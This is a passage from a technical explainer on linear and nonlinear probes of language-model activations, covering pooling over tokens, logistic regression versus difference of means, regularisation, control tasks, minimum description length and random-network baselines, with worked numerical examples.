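A researcher can also add text to create a suitable position for the probe to read. Kumar and colleagues ended each problem with an equals sign, as in "23 × 17 =", and read the activation there, just before the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" after a conversation, filled in the reply "Yes." in one copy and "No." in another, and subtracted one probe score from the other. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out. However, the added question changes the experiment,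 because the model may work out the answer only in response to it.

### One token or the whole text

A linear probe can give each token j a score w · x_j, where x_j is the token's activation. To score a whole text, the researcher can use the last token's score, the average score or the highest score. The last token's score depends on the information available after the model has processed the whole text. The average measures how strongly the property is present throughout, which suits a property such as formal style. The highest score indicates whether the property occurs anywhere, which suits a task such as finding one dangerous request in a long document.

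The table gives the main formulas for a text of n tokens. Most follow *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study.

| Probe | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear | (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j |
| Mean-pooled multilayer | (1/n) Σ_j A₁ ReLU(A₂ x_j) |
| Attention | Σ_h Σ_j a_hj (v_h · y_j), with a_hj = exp(q_h · y_j) / Σ_k exp(q_h · y_k) |
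| Maximum over tokens | Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j) |
| Maximum over windows | max_t [Σ_j a_j (v · y_j) / Σ_j a_j], with j running over the tokens in window t |

A₁ and A₂ are fitted matrices, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the last three rows, y_j is either the activation itself or the output of a small network applied to it. Each h is a "head", a separate copy of the calculation with its own fitted vectors. In the attention probe, the query vector q_h sets each token's weight, and the value vector v_h sets what the token adds to the score. The window probe slides a fixed-length window along the text, computes a weighted average inside it at each position and keeps the highest. Kramár and colleagues used windows of 10 tokens, while *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used unweighted averages over 16.

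For a linear probe, averaging the activations and then scoring the average gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. With the maximum, the order matters. Some studies use "max pooling" to mean taking the largest value in each activation dimension across tokens. The resulting vector can combine values from many tokens, so it may not resemble any single token's activation. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) used this version on sentences about companies' environmental, social and governance records. It worked best for the social and governance topics, while the last token worked best for the environmental one.

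Other comparisons are equally mixed. EleutherAI found that averaging beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another. Sadeghi and Becker got better results from the last token than from max pooling for truthfulness and sentiment in all three models. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), averaging over only the words of the question was competitive with the last token on one dataset but less stable on the other.

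Agarwal's comparison is the broadest, with 19 pooling rules, 17 concepts and three models. The best rule, which uses windows, had an average AUROC of 0.780, against 0.764 for the last token. Six of the concepts were so easy that every rule scored above 0.90, which narrows the average gap. On six concepts of medium difficulty, the window rule led by 0.042 to 0.113. Nearly all the passages had between 300 and 500 tokens, so these results don't show how the rules perform when a short relevant part sits in a very long text.

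### Ten relevant tokens in 10,000

Suppose that probe scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that their mean is 0 for ordinary tokens and 5 for relevant tokens. One text has 10,000 ordinary tokens, and another includes 10 adjacent relevant tokens.

| Score of the text | No relevant tokens | Ten relevant tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.005 |
| Highest token | about 3.9 | about 6.5 |
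| Highest average of 10 adjacent tokens | about 1.2 | about 5 |

The ten tokens raise the average by 10 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.005. The average itself varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the AUROC is about 0.64. In a text of 100 tokens, the same ten would raise the average by 0.5, which is five times the standard deviation at that length (0.1), and the AUROC would be almost 1. A probe that averages can therefore work well on short texts and fail on long ones.

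The maximum keeps the signal, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. A single ordinary token scores above 4 with a probability of about 0.00003. With a cut-off at 4, the chance that at least one of n ordinary tokens exceeds it is

1 − (1 − 0.00003)ⁿ

which is about 0.3% for 100 tokens and 27% for 10,000. Raising the cut-off to 4.75 reduces the false alarms in the long text to about 1%, and in this example the probe would still catch the relevant passage more than 99.9% of the time. With a weaker signal, a higher cut-off would cause it to miss many more.

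Averaging scores over a window before taking the maximum reduces the noise. The average score of ten ordinary tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so a cut-off at 2 would produce a false alarm in about one text in a million and almost never miss the relevant passage. This works because the ten relevant tokens are adjacent. If they were hundreds of tokens apart, each window would contain at most one, which would raise its average by only 0.5.

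An attention probe can also lose the signal as a text gets longer. If q · y is 5 higher for relevant tokens than for ordinary ones, each relevant token gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of an ordinary token. Ten relevant tokens receive 94% of the total weight in a text of 100 tokens, but only 13% in a text of 10,000. The score falls from about 4.7 to 0.65, so a cut-off chosen on short texts would miss the signal in the longer one.

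False alarms can be much more common than this calculation suggests, because real tokens are not independent and unusual but harmless passages can produce high scores. In Kramár and colleagues' tests on very long prompts, a mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of cyberattack requests, while one maximum-based probe caught them all but flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

### Logistic regression and difference of means

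Once the researcher has chosen the activations, a linear probe still needs a direction. Among all directions of the same length, the difference of means gives the largest gap between the average scores of the two classes. Logistic regression also takes the scatter within each class into account. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how the activation's numbers vary together within a class, logistic regression with enough data finds the direction

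w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is also the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, which maximises the gap between the classes relative to the variation within them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this direction is the same as the difference of means when the variation is equal in every direction. The two directions differ when features are correlated.

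Suppose the class averages differ by 2 in the first of two numbers and not at all in the second. Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because both also depend on sentence length. The difference of means points along (1, 0), but the formula above gives (1, −0.8). The second number can't separate the classes by itself, but subtracting 0.8 times its value from the first number removes much of the effect of sentence length and raises the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99.

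This advantage depends on the correlation staying the same. The following table applies both directions, fitted at a correlation of 0.8, to new texts.

| Correlation in new texts | AUROC, difference of means | AUROC, adjusted direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| −0.8 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) presents the same effect as a weakness of logistic regression for finding how a model represents truth. If another feature's direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts away from that feature and no longer recovers the truth direction. The paper recommends using the difference of means to find the direction, and adding a covariance correction when classifying more data of the same kind.

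Sadeghi and Becker compared corrected directions with the plain difference of means on held-out examples of two kinds, answers to trivia-style questions and reviews of restaurants and businesses. The corrected directions reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The held-out examples came from the same datasets as those used in the fit, which gives an advantage to a method that exploits correlations in those datasets. When they changed the models' activations instead of reading them, directions closer to the difference of means worked better.

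The difference of means can also be more stable than logistic regression. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted directions on separate halves of the data and compared them. For English texts in one model, the agreement between halves was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for logistic regression, where 1 means identical directions. Both values were close to zero for Yoruba, so the difference of means isn't always stable.

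### More dimensions than examples

The covariance correction needs a further adjustment when examples are scarce. With 500 examples and activations of 4,096 numbers, the estimated covariance matrix shows variation in at most 498 independent directions. In the other 3,598, examples of the same class appear not to vary at all. The inverse Σ⁻¹ therefore doesn't exist, because computing it would require dividing by zero in those directions.

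Regularisation solves this by adding the same amount λ to the variance in every direction:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where I is the identity matrix. Along directions with estimated variances of 9, 1 and 0, a λ of 1 means dividing the difference between the class averages by 10, 2 and 1. If λ is very small, the apparently noiseless directions dominate, although they may look noiseless only because there are so few examples. If λ is very large, the division is almost the same everywhere and the result approaches the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker got the best detection with λ near the average variance per dimension. That average was about 0.01 in their Llama model but between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so a value of λ that works for one model may be useless for another unless the researcher rescales the activations first.

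Logistic regression has a similar range, because its penalty λ‖w‖² influences the direction of the weights as well as their size. With a very weak penalty and classes that a linear probe can separate perfectly, the direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between them, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. With a very strong one, all the weights are close to zero and the probe assigns every example roughly the same probability r, the share of positive examples. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero then gives

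2λw ≈ r(1 − r)(μ₁ − μ₀)

so strongly regularised logistic regression points in the same direction as the difference of means.

Researchers often choose the penalty by cross-validation. EleutherAI, for example, divided the fitting data into five parts and tried four strengths of weight decay, a closely related penalty. It used each part once to check a probe fitted to the other four, and did not use the test set to choose the strength.

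### Simple probes and expressive ones

The main argument for simple probes in research on what a model represents comes from the Othello work. A multilayer probe may compute the property itself, while a linear probe succeeds only if the property, or something that accompanies it, is already easy to read from the activations. Simple probes also have fewer parameters, so they are less likely to overfit a small dataset.

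The argument for more expressive probes is that a model may not store a property along a single direction. Suppose it places the digits 0 to 9 at equal distances around a circle, so that 9 is next to 0. The position identifies the digit exactly, but the best linear prediction of its value has an R² of only 0.63, because the value jumps from 9 back to 0. A linear probe for whether the digit is even also does poorly, because the even and odd digits alternate around the circle and have the same average position, so their difference of means is zero.

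Kumar and colleagues found shapes of this kind in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Pythia. They studied 108 quantities from two-digit addition and multiplication, such as digits, carries and partial products. In 89% of the combinations of model, layer and quantity, the average activations for different values varied more than they did when the labels were shuffled. The typical quantity took up nine directions. They then fitted several named shapes to the activations within those directions. In all 338 comparisons with strong support for one shape, the best fit was either a torus, formed from two circles, or a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the value.

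These results support reading several directions at once, but not necessarily using a large neural network as a probe. Kumar and colleagues found the directions with linear methods, then fitted curves with a few parameters. A curve may also represent a quantity related to the label rather than the labeled quantity itself. They attributed 81% of the shapes they tested to such related quantities. For example, the last digit of 23 × 17 is related to the digits 3 and 7 because it follows from 3 × 7 = 21.

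Information can also lie across many tokens and layers. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, built a probe that first combines the tokens within each layer and then combines the layers:

v_l = Σ_j α_lj x_lj and v = Σ_l β_l v_l

Here x_lj is the activation of token j at layer l, and a linear classifier reads the final vector v. The study compared three ways of combining the activations to detect toxic prompts to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of toxic prompts that the probe flags with the share of flagged prompts that are toxic. Fixed pooling scored 73.5%, weights from a simple fitted formula 80.5%, and full self-attention 84.5%. The three methods ranked in the same order on two other models. For toxic prompts, the fitted weights were spread over layers 17 to 28, and no single layer dominated.

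The simple formula added only about 100,000 parameters, compared with 35 million for self-attention, yet it accounted for 7 of the 11 points gained. This suggests that much of the improvement came from choosing where to read. But the formula would still give little weight to ten relevant tokens among 10,000. It limits each token's score to between −1 and 1 before turning scores into weights, so no token can receive more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. The ten relevant tokens together could get at most 0.7% of the total weight.

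The "axial" probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues is a small transformer that reads a grid of activations, with six layers along one side and the tokens of the last question and answer along the other. It first reduces each activation to 256 numbers. Each of its four blocks applies attention across the tokens within each layer, then across the layers at each token. The score comes from the final token. For 100 tokens, splitting attention this way requires 6 × 100² + 100 × 6² = 63,600 comparisons, whereas comparing every point on the grid with every other would require 600² = 360,000.

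For a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the axial probe has 7.3 million parameters, about 300 times as many as the six linear probes together. Hollinsworth and colleagues could fit it because they had about 153,000 labelled transcripts. But on most of the larger models, the four forms of probe they tested scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial probe scored 0.98 and the linear ones 0.89.

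A fair comparison also requires a well-fitted simple probe. An attention probe with eight heads always beat an averaging probe when EleutherAI fitted both with the AdamW optimiser. When EleutherAI fitted the averaging probe with LBFGS, which suited that probe better, the attention probe won most of the time, but not always. On the second collection of datasets, the attention probe was not clearly better than reading the last token, although it can in principle learn to do that.

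## When does high probe accuracy say something about the model?

The more expressive a probe is, the more of a task it can do by itself. In the extreme case, a second large language model used as the probe could, with enough labelled examples, learn to tag parts of speech or judge sentiment from almost any activations that differ between texts. Its accuracy would be no evidence about the first model. A linear probe reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In most probing tasks the text already determines the answer, and the model computes its activations from the text, so a high score means little without a baseline.

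### The text already has the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took literally the common description of a probe as a way to find out how much information activations contain about a label. Information theory measures this as the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where T is the label and R the activation. H(T), the entropy, is the average number of bits it takes to specify the label for someone who has not seen the activation, and H(T | R) is the average number it still takes afterwards. With two equally likely labels, H(T) is 1 bit. An activation that always settles the label brings H(T | R) down to 0.

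According to the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, no calculation on R can increase its information about T. Pimentel and colleagues apply this twice. With S for the text and f for the language model,

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; f⁻¹(f(S))) = I(T; S)

The model computes the activations f(S) from the text, so they can't contain more information about the label than the text does. They can't contain less either, because f⁻¹ could in principle recover the text from them. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does.

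A text can be recovered from its activations only if no other text produces exactly the same ones. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences would almost never produce the same vector if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. In a model that processes text from left to right, the result for a single token's activation applies to the text up to that token.

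The proof also applies to untrained models. A network with random weights still gives different texts different activations, so its activations contain all the information too. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a model that has learned grammar from one that has learned nothing. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would only teach us about language, for example how much the rest of a sentence helps to determine a word's part of speech. They also conclude that researchers estimating mutual information should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because every real probe underestimates it and the most accurate one underestimates it least.

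Their own measurements show that this account is incomplete. They trained deep neural probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages and measured how much uncertainty about the label remained. They compared vectors from a multilingual BERT with two kinds of vector that depend only on the word: trained fastText embeddings and one-hot vectors, which only identify the word.

| Bits of uncertainty about the part of speech | English | Turkish |
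|---|---|---|
| With no vector | 3.61 | 3.03 |
| With the one-hot vector | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| With the fastText vector | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| With the BERT vector | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The theorem concerns the information in the vectors, not how much of it a probe extracts, so it is consistent with two of these comparisons that seem to contradict it. A fastText vector is a function of the word, so it can't contain more information than the word, yet it left less uncertainty than the one-hot vector in both languages. A BERT vector determines the word, so it can't contain less information than the fastText vector, yet it left more uncertainty in Turkish. The Turkish probes had fewer than 38,000 words to learn from. Unlike one-hot vectors, fastText vectors place similar words close together, which helps a probe guess the tag of a word it has rarely or never seen.

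As Alain and Bengio argued, a probe score measures how easy a property is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as another way to understand probing and urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly. Ease of extraction is worth knowing because each attention or MLP step begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, apart from some rescaling. The next step could therefore immediately pick up a property that a linear probe can read, though the model may still ignore it.

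The amount of data matters as much as the form of the probe. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that the original argument requires a probe that matches the true distribution of the labels, which no real probe does. It replaces mutual information with the amount of information a learner can extract from a limited dataset. By this measure, when examples are very scarce, BERT's high-dimensional vectors can leave the learner with less information than a simple categorical distribution provides. With plenty of English data, ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, made more information available than the other contextual models.

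### Control tasks and selectivity

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggested comparing them to craftspeople, because a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn a task as well as on the representations it is given. To measure that ability, they trained the probe on a second task that only the probe, and not the model, could have learned.

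They used part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, which has 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely than rare ones, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. If "cat" drew the tag for past-tense verbs, it was labelled a past-tense verb in every sentence. No language model could have learned these labels from ordinary text, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. It can still do well on new sentences, because most of the words in them also appear in the fitting data. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

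The table shows results for the first layer above the word vectors in ELMo, in per cent.

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score within 0.3 points of one another on the real tags, but the large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by more than 20 points on the control task. Its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during fitting and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, slightly reduced the large probe's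 selectivity, to 4.1.

The choice is harder when the nonlinear probe is clearly better at the real task. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to predict which word each word depends on, with a control task in which each word always attached to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% of the real links right and a simpler bilinear probe got 89.0%, but the hidden-layer probe also got 93.0% on the control task. They accept that the simpler probe may be unable to extract some syntactic information. In such cases they would use a nonlinear probe and constrain it until its selectivity improved.

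A control task needs a regularity that a memorising probe can exploit. For example, a researcher might be probing for the truth of statements about cities. If each statement gets its own random label, every probe will average about 50% on new statements, so the researcher can't tell which probes memorise. If all statements about a city share one random label, a probe that has only memorised each city's label will succeed on new statements about those cities.

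Pimentel and colleagues object that memorisation is also part of knowing a language, since people have to learn words one at a time, and that control tasks remove the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one tag. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table that returns the stored tag for known words and the most common tag for new ones. If 3% of the words in the test are new and the most common tag covers 13% of words, the table's accuracy is 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or about 97%, even though it uses the activations only to identify each word.

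#### Control accuracy depends on the activations too

Control tasks assume that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by running the same control task on a trained GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset parameters. If the assumption is right, control accuracy should be the same on both.

They used two ordinary probes, a logistic regression and a multilayer probe, and a third method, prompting, which has no separate classifier. Prompting places 200 fitted vectors in front of the sentence, and these vectors lead the frozen model to produce the label as its next token.

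| Accuracy in per cent | Trained, real tags | Trained, control | Random, real tags | Random, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Multilayer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell for all three probes, and for prompting it fell almost to zero. Although the labels are random, the probe must recognise each word to look up its label, and this is much easier with trained activations. Selectivity also gives a misleading ranking here. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model, at 19.8 points, but the random-model test suggests that it learns the least on its own, since it barely beat the 12.6% accuracy of always choosing the most common tag.

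Hewitt and Liang had used this dependence to compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer and that the probe uses this, so its higher accuracy there doesn't show that the first layer represents parts of speech better. This explanation works only if control accuracy measures something about the activations.

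High control accuracy can mean that the probe memorises well, that the activations make words easy to recognise, or both. Low control accuracy is easier to interpret. If a linear probe gets 64% on the control task and 97% on the real tags, it did not reach 97% by memorising an arbitrary tag for each word. It may still rely on general features of the words, such as their endings, rather than on anything the model computed from the sentence.

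### Description length

A probe that memorises labels must be trained on nearly every word it will label, while a probe that uses a clear pattern needs only a few examples. Final accuracy does not measure this difference. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring the total number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to communicate the probe.

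Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. If both have the same probe, and it assigns the correct label a probability p, Alice can send Bob that label in −log₂ p bits. That takes 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.07 bits when p is 0.95, and 6.6 bits when p is 0.01. But Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, and sending its weights would take many bits.

The online code avoids this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any probe, using log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Both of them then fit the same kind of probe to these labels, with the same random seed, so they end up with identical probes. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block, they both refit on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

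L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(y_{t_i+1}, …, y_{t_{i+1}} | x_{t_i+1}, …, x_{t_{i+1}})

where t_i is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, p_i is the probe fitted to those labels, and x and y are the activations and labels of the next block. A probe that learns slowly pays for it in the early blocks.

Suppose two probes learn to predict a binary label from 800 examples. Probe A reads activations from a layer where the property is easy to find, and probe B reads them from a layer where it is hard to find. After fitting on all 800 examples, both classify 97% of a separate test set correctly. The table gives the probability that each probe assigned to the correct labels while Alice was sending them. These are geometric means over each block, so the number of bits needed to send a block is the number of labels in it times −log₂ of the probability.

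| Labels sent | Probe A: probability | Probe A: bits | Probe B: probability | Probe B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | no probe | 100 | no probe | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 201 to 400 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.60 | 147 |
| 401 to 800 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.80 | 129 |
| Total | | 160 | | 476 |

Without a probe, the message would take 800 bits. The two probes have the same final accuracy, but one probe's code is three times as long as the other's.

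Voita and Titov applied the online code to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors before they take in any information from the rest of the sentence.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
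| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was almost twice as long. The vector for "love" at this layer doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, so the probe can't tell from it whether the word is a noun or a verb, but it can look up the word's one random tag. The code for the random tags was longer because similar words don't share them, so the probe needed many more examples to learn them. Voita and Titov present this as a case where accuracy gives the wrong answer, but accuracy correctly measures how well the probe predicts the tags, not how hard they are to learn.

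A probe on the word vectors alone (layer 0) scores 93.7%. The score rises to 97.5% at layer 1, so the context adds less than four points. Part-of-speech tagging is therefore a poor task for showing that a model analyses sentences, as Pimentel and colleagues also concluded from their results.

A second method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. Researchers therefore don't have to choose the probe's size by hand, as Hewitt and Liang did. The results were similar to those of the first method. At layer 0, the probe for the real tags kept 33 and 49 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the random tags kept 214 and 137. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. The probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 with one random seed and less accurate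 with another, but the code was always clearly shorter for layer 1.

The advantage is smaller when the comparison is with an untrained network. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced the weights above them with random matrices. On a different dataset, tagging accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, with code lengths of 192 and 294 kilobits. They consider the difference in code length much more informative. But the probe makes almost twice as many errors on the random network (4.3% against 2.2%), while the code is only about one and a half times as long. The two measures also give similar results for how much the random layers contribute. The word vectors alone gave 91.3% and 462 kilobits, so the random layers provide 68% of the trained layers' gain in accuracy and 62% of their saving in bits.

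Code lengths are comparable only if the labels, the blocks and the type of probe are the same. A researcher can use them to compare two layers, two models, or a real task and its control, but a single length, such as 96 kilobits, has no meaning by itself.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Random layers help with tagging because they mix information from neighbouring words into each vector without destroying it. They contain no learned grammar, but the probe can learn from labelled examples which mixtures go with which tags. Comparing the model with an untrained network therefore separates what training added from what the architecture and input already provide.

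What counts as an "untrained" network varies between papers. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on an untrained network tagged 96.3% of words correctly, only 0.9 points below ELMo's first layer. In Li, Cotterell and Sachan's random GPT-2, the best of the three probes reached 47.9%. Probably the most important difference between the experiments is that Hewitt and Liang's random network received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, while nothing in the random GPT-2 had been trained. The first baseline tests what the layers above the word vectors have learned, and the second tests what the whole model has learned. Readers can't tell which of these a paper tested if it only reports "a random baseline".

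*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are all random. It passes 300 texts from IMDb film reviews through the model and averages the activations over the tokens of each text. It then tests whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with whether the review is positive or negative. Many of these correlations are statistically significant at the usual threshold. A simple probe on the same activations also classifies new reviews better than chance.

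The correlations come from testing many combinations at once, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove them. The probe's success is not due to chance, because the words of a review do indicate its sentiment. Even with random weights, each word contributes its own pattern to the average, so the average works roughly like a blurred word count. A probe can learn from labelled reviews that the pattern for "awful" goes with negative ones. Its success therefore doesn't show that the network represents sentiment.

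The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for the number of tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a linear probe looks for a property that the model arranges in a circle.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so the data can't show which is right.
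- A mismatch between measurement and claim: the researcher measures one thing and reports another, for instance when a probe can decode a property and the paper claims that the network computes it.

The random BERT combines the first and last of these problems. According to the paper, non-identifiability is the most serious, because more data of the same kind will not fix it. In probing, it helps to restrict the permitted explanations, for example by requiring the probe to be linear.

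#### Testing against many random networks

One untrained network can be unusually good or bad, so the paper proposes using many. The researcher resets the weights B times, fits a new probe each time and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches or beats the trained one, since p is then 1/21.

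In a test with 1,000 review texts, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the 100 random copies. For parts of speech in 500 sentences, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. A third experiment repeated part of Gurnee and Tegmark's work on places with Pythia-160m, a small language model, and kept its trained word vectors in the random copies. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45 for latitude and longitude, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random layers, but only slightly better than the word vectors. Most of the map that the probe found in this model was therefore already in the vectors for the pieces of the place names.

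Failing the test doesn't mean the model lacks the property. Sentiment is easy to guess from individual words, which leaves a trained model little room to beat the random copies. A harder task, such as reviews that praise a film in negative words, might have separated them. Even on sentiment, BERT's later layers did show a growing advantage. Passing is also limited evidence, because with enough data a tiny difference becomes significant. The size of the trained model's lead over the random copies is more useful than whether it passes.

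The paper lists other ways to construct a comparison network, including resetting a single block of layers, using an earlier checkpoint from training and rotating the activations at random. Rotation is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe. If Q is a rotation, then (Qw) · (Qh) = w · h, so a probe on the rotated activations can reproduce every score of the original by rotating its weights too, with the same penalty ‖w‖². Rotation does test claims about individual units, because it spreads each unit's activity over many others. None of these comparisons reveals a confound in the texts, since the trained model may have learned to represent the confound more clearly than the comparison network does.

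### Predicting the activations from the property

If random networks are wide enough, a linear probe can read almost any smoothly varying property from them. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt base their critique of linear probing, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), on this result. If two hidden units compute ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) for a number z, subtracting the second from the first gives z, and adding them gives |z|. With hundreds of units that bend at random places, weighted sums can approximate practically any smooth curve, so a linear probe can read z, z² and many other functions of z from the same network, even though none of them has a special role in it.

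For any permitted error, a wide enough layer of random features almost certainly has a linear readout that computes the property to within that error, provided that the property is a sufficiently regular function of the input. But this limit theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe can find the readout from a limited number of labelled examples. To classify statements that a city is in a certain country, the readout would have to encode which country each city is in, and a probe trained on 500 statements can't learn this for cities that don't appear in them. Random features are therefore a stronger objection to probes for simple quantities with plentiful data than to probes for facts that the model must have learned.

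Kutluozen and colleagues propose running the prediction in the other direction as well. They call the score of an ordinary probe the forward R². Reverse prediction fits a linear function from the property z to the whole activation f(x) and measures how much of the activations' variance it explains:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

Here E is the average over inputs, and W and μ are the matrix and constant vector that give the best fit. The result is near 1 if the activations are almost entirely a linear function of the property, and near 0 if the property accounts for only a small part of their variation.

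Suppose an activation has ten numbers. The first is the property itself, with a variance of 1, and the other nine vary independently of it and of one another.

| Variance of each of the other nine | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Highest possible reverse R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The forward probe is perfect in every case because it only has to read the first number. The last column gives the ceiling on reverse R² that Kutluozen and colleagues derive, which for a single property is the share of variance along the activations' most variable direction. In the second row, the reverse R² of 0.10 is the highest any single direction could reach. In the third row, the property's reverse R² is only a quarter of the ceiling.

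#### The simulation

To test the measure, Kutluozen and colleagues built a small, fully known system. For each input, they drew two random numbers between −1 and 1 and used a fixed set of 256 random cosine waves to turn them into a longer vector. They then fed this vector to a network with one ReLU layer. They compared randomly initialized, untrained networks with networks trained, sometimes with weight decay, to make the two original numbers readable by a linear function. These are the results for networks with 1,024 units.

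| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The forward score of the random networks reached about 1 by a width of roughly 100 units. An ordinary probe would have found no difference between the three. In the network trained with weight decay, two directions accounted for 99.6% of all variance, compared with 25% in the random one. Kutluozen and colleagues' explanation for the effect of weight decay is that if the two numbers took up little of the variance, the readout would need large weights, which weight decay penalises.

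The simulation favours the measure because the trained network only had to report these two numbers. A language model has to represent thousands of things, so the reverse R² for any one of them will usually be low.

#### Real models

The only real models Kutluozen and colleagues tested were vision models. In one test, they generated pictures of people and animals in a landscape and probed for the objects' 12 position coordinates. The main model, DINOv3, had an average forward R² of 0.88. An untrained copy reached 0.33, or 0.66 with a better choice of penalty, so random features at 768 dimensions were still far from the limit in the theorem. The reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. They also calculated the ceiling for one of the two drawing styles, and there the trained model reached 35% of it and the untrained one 5%.

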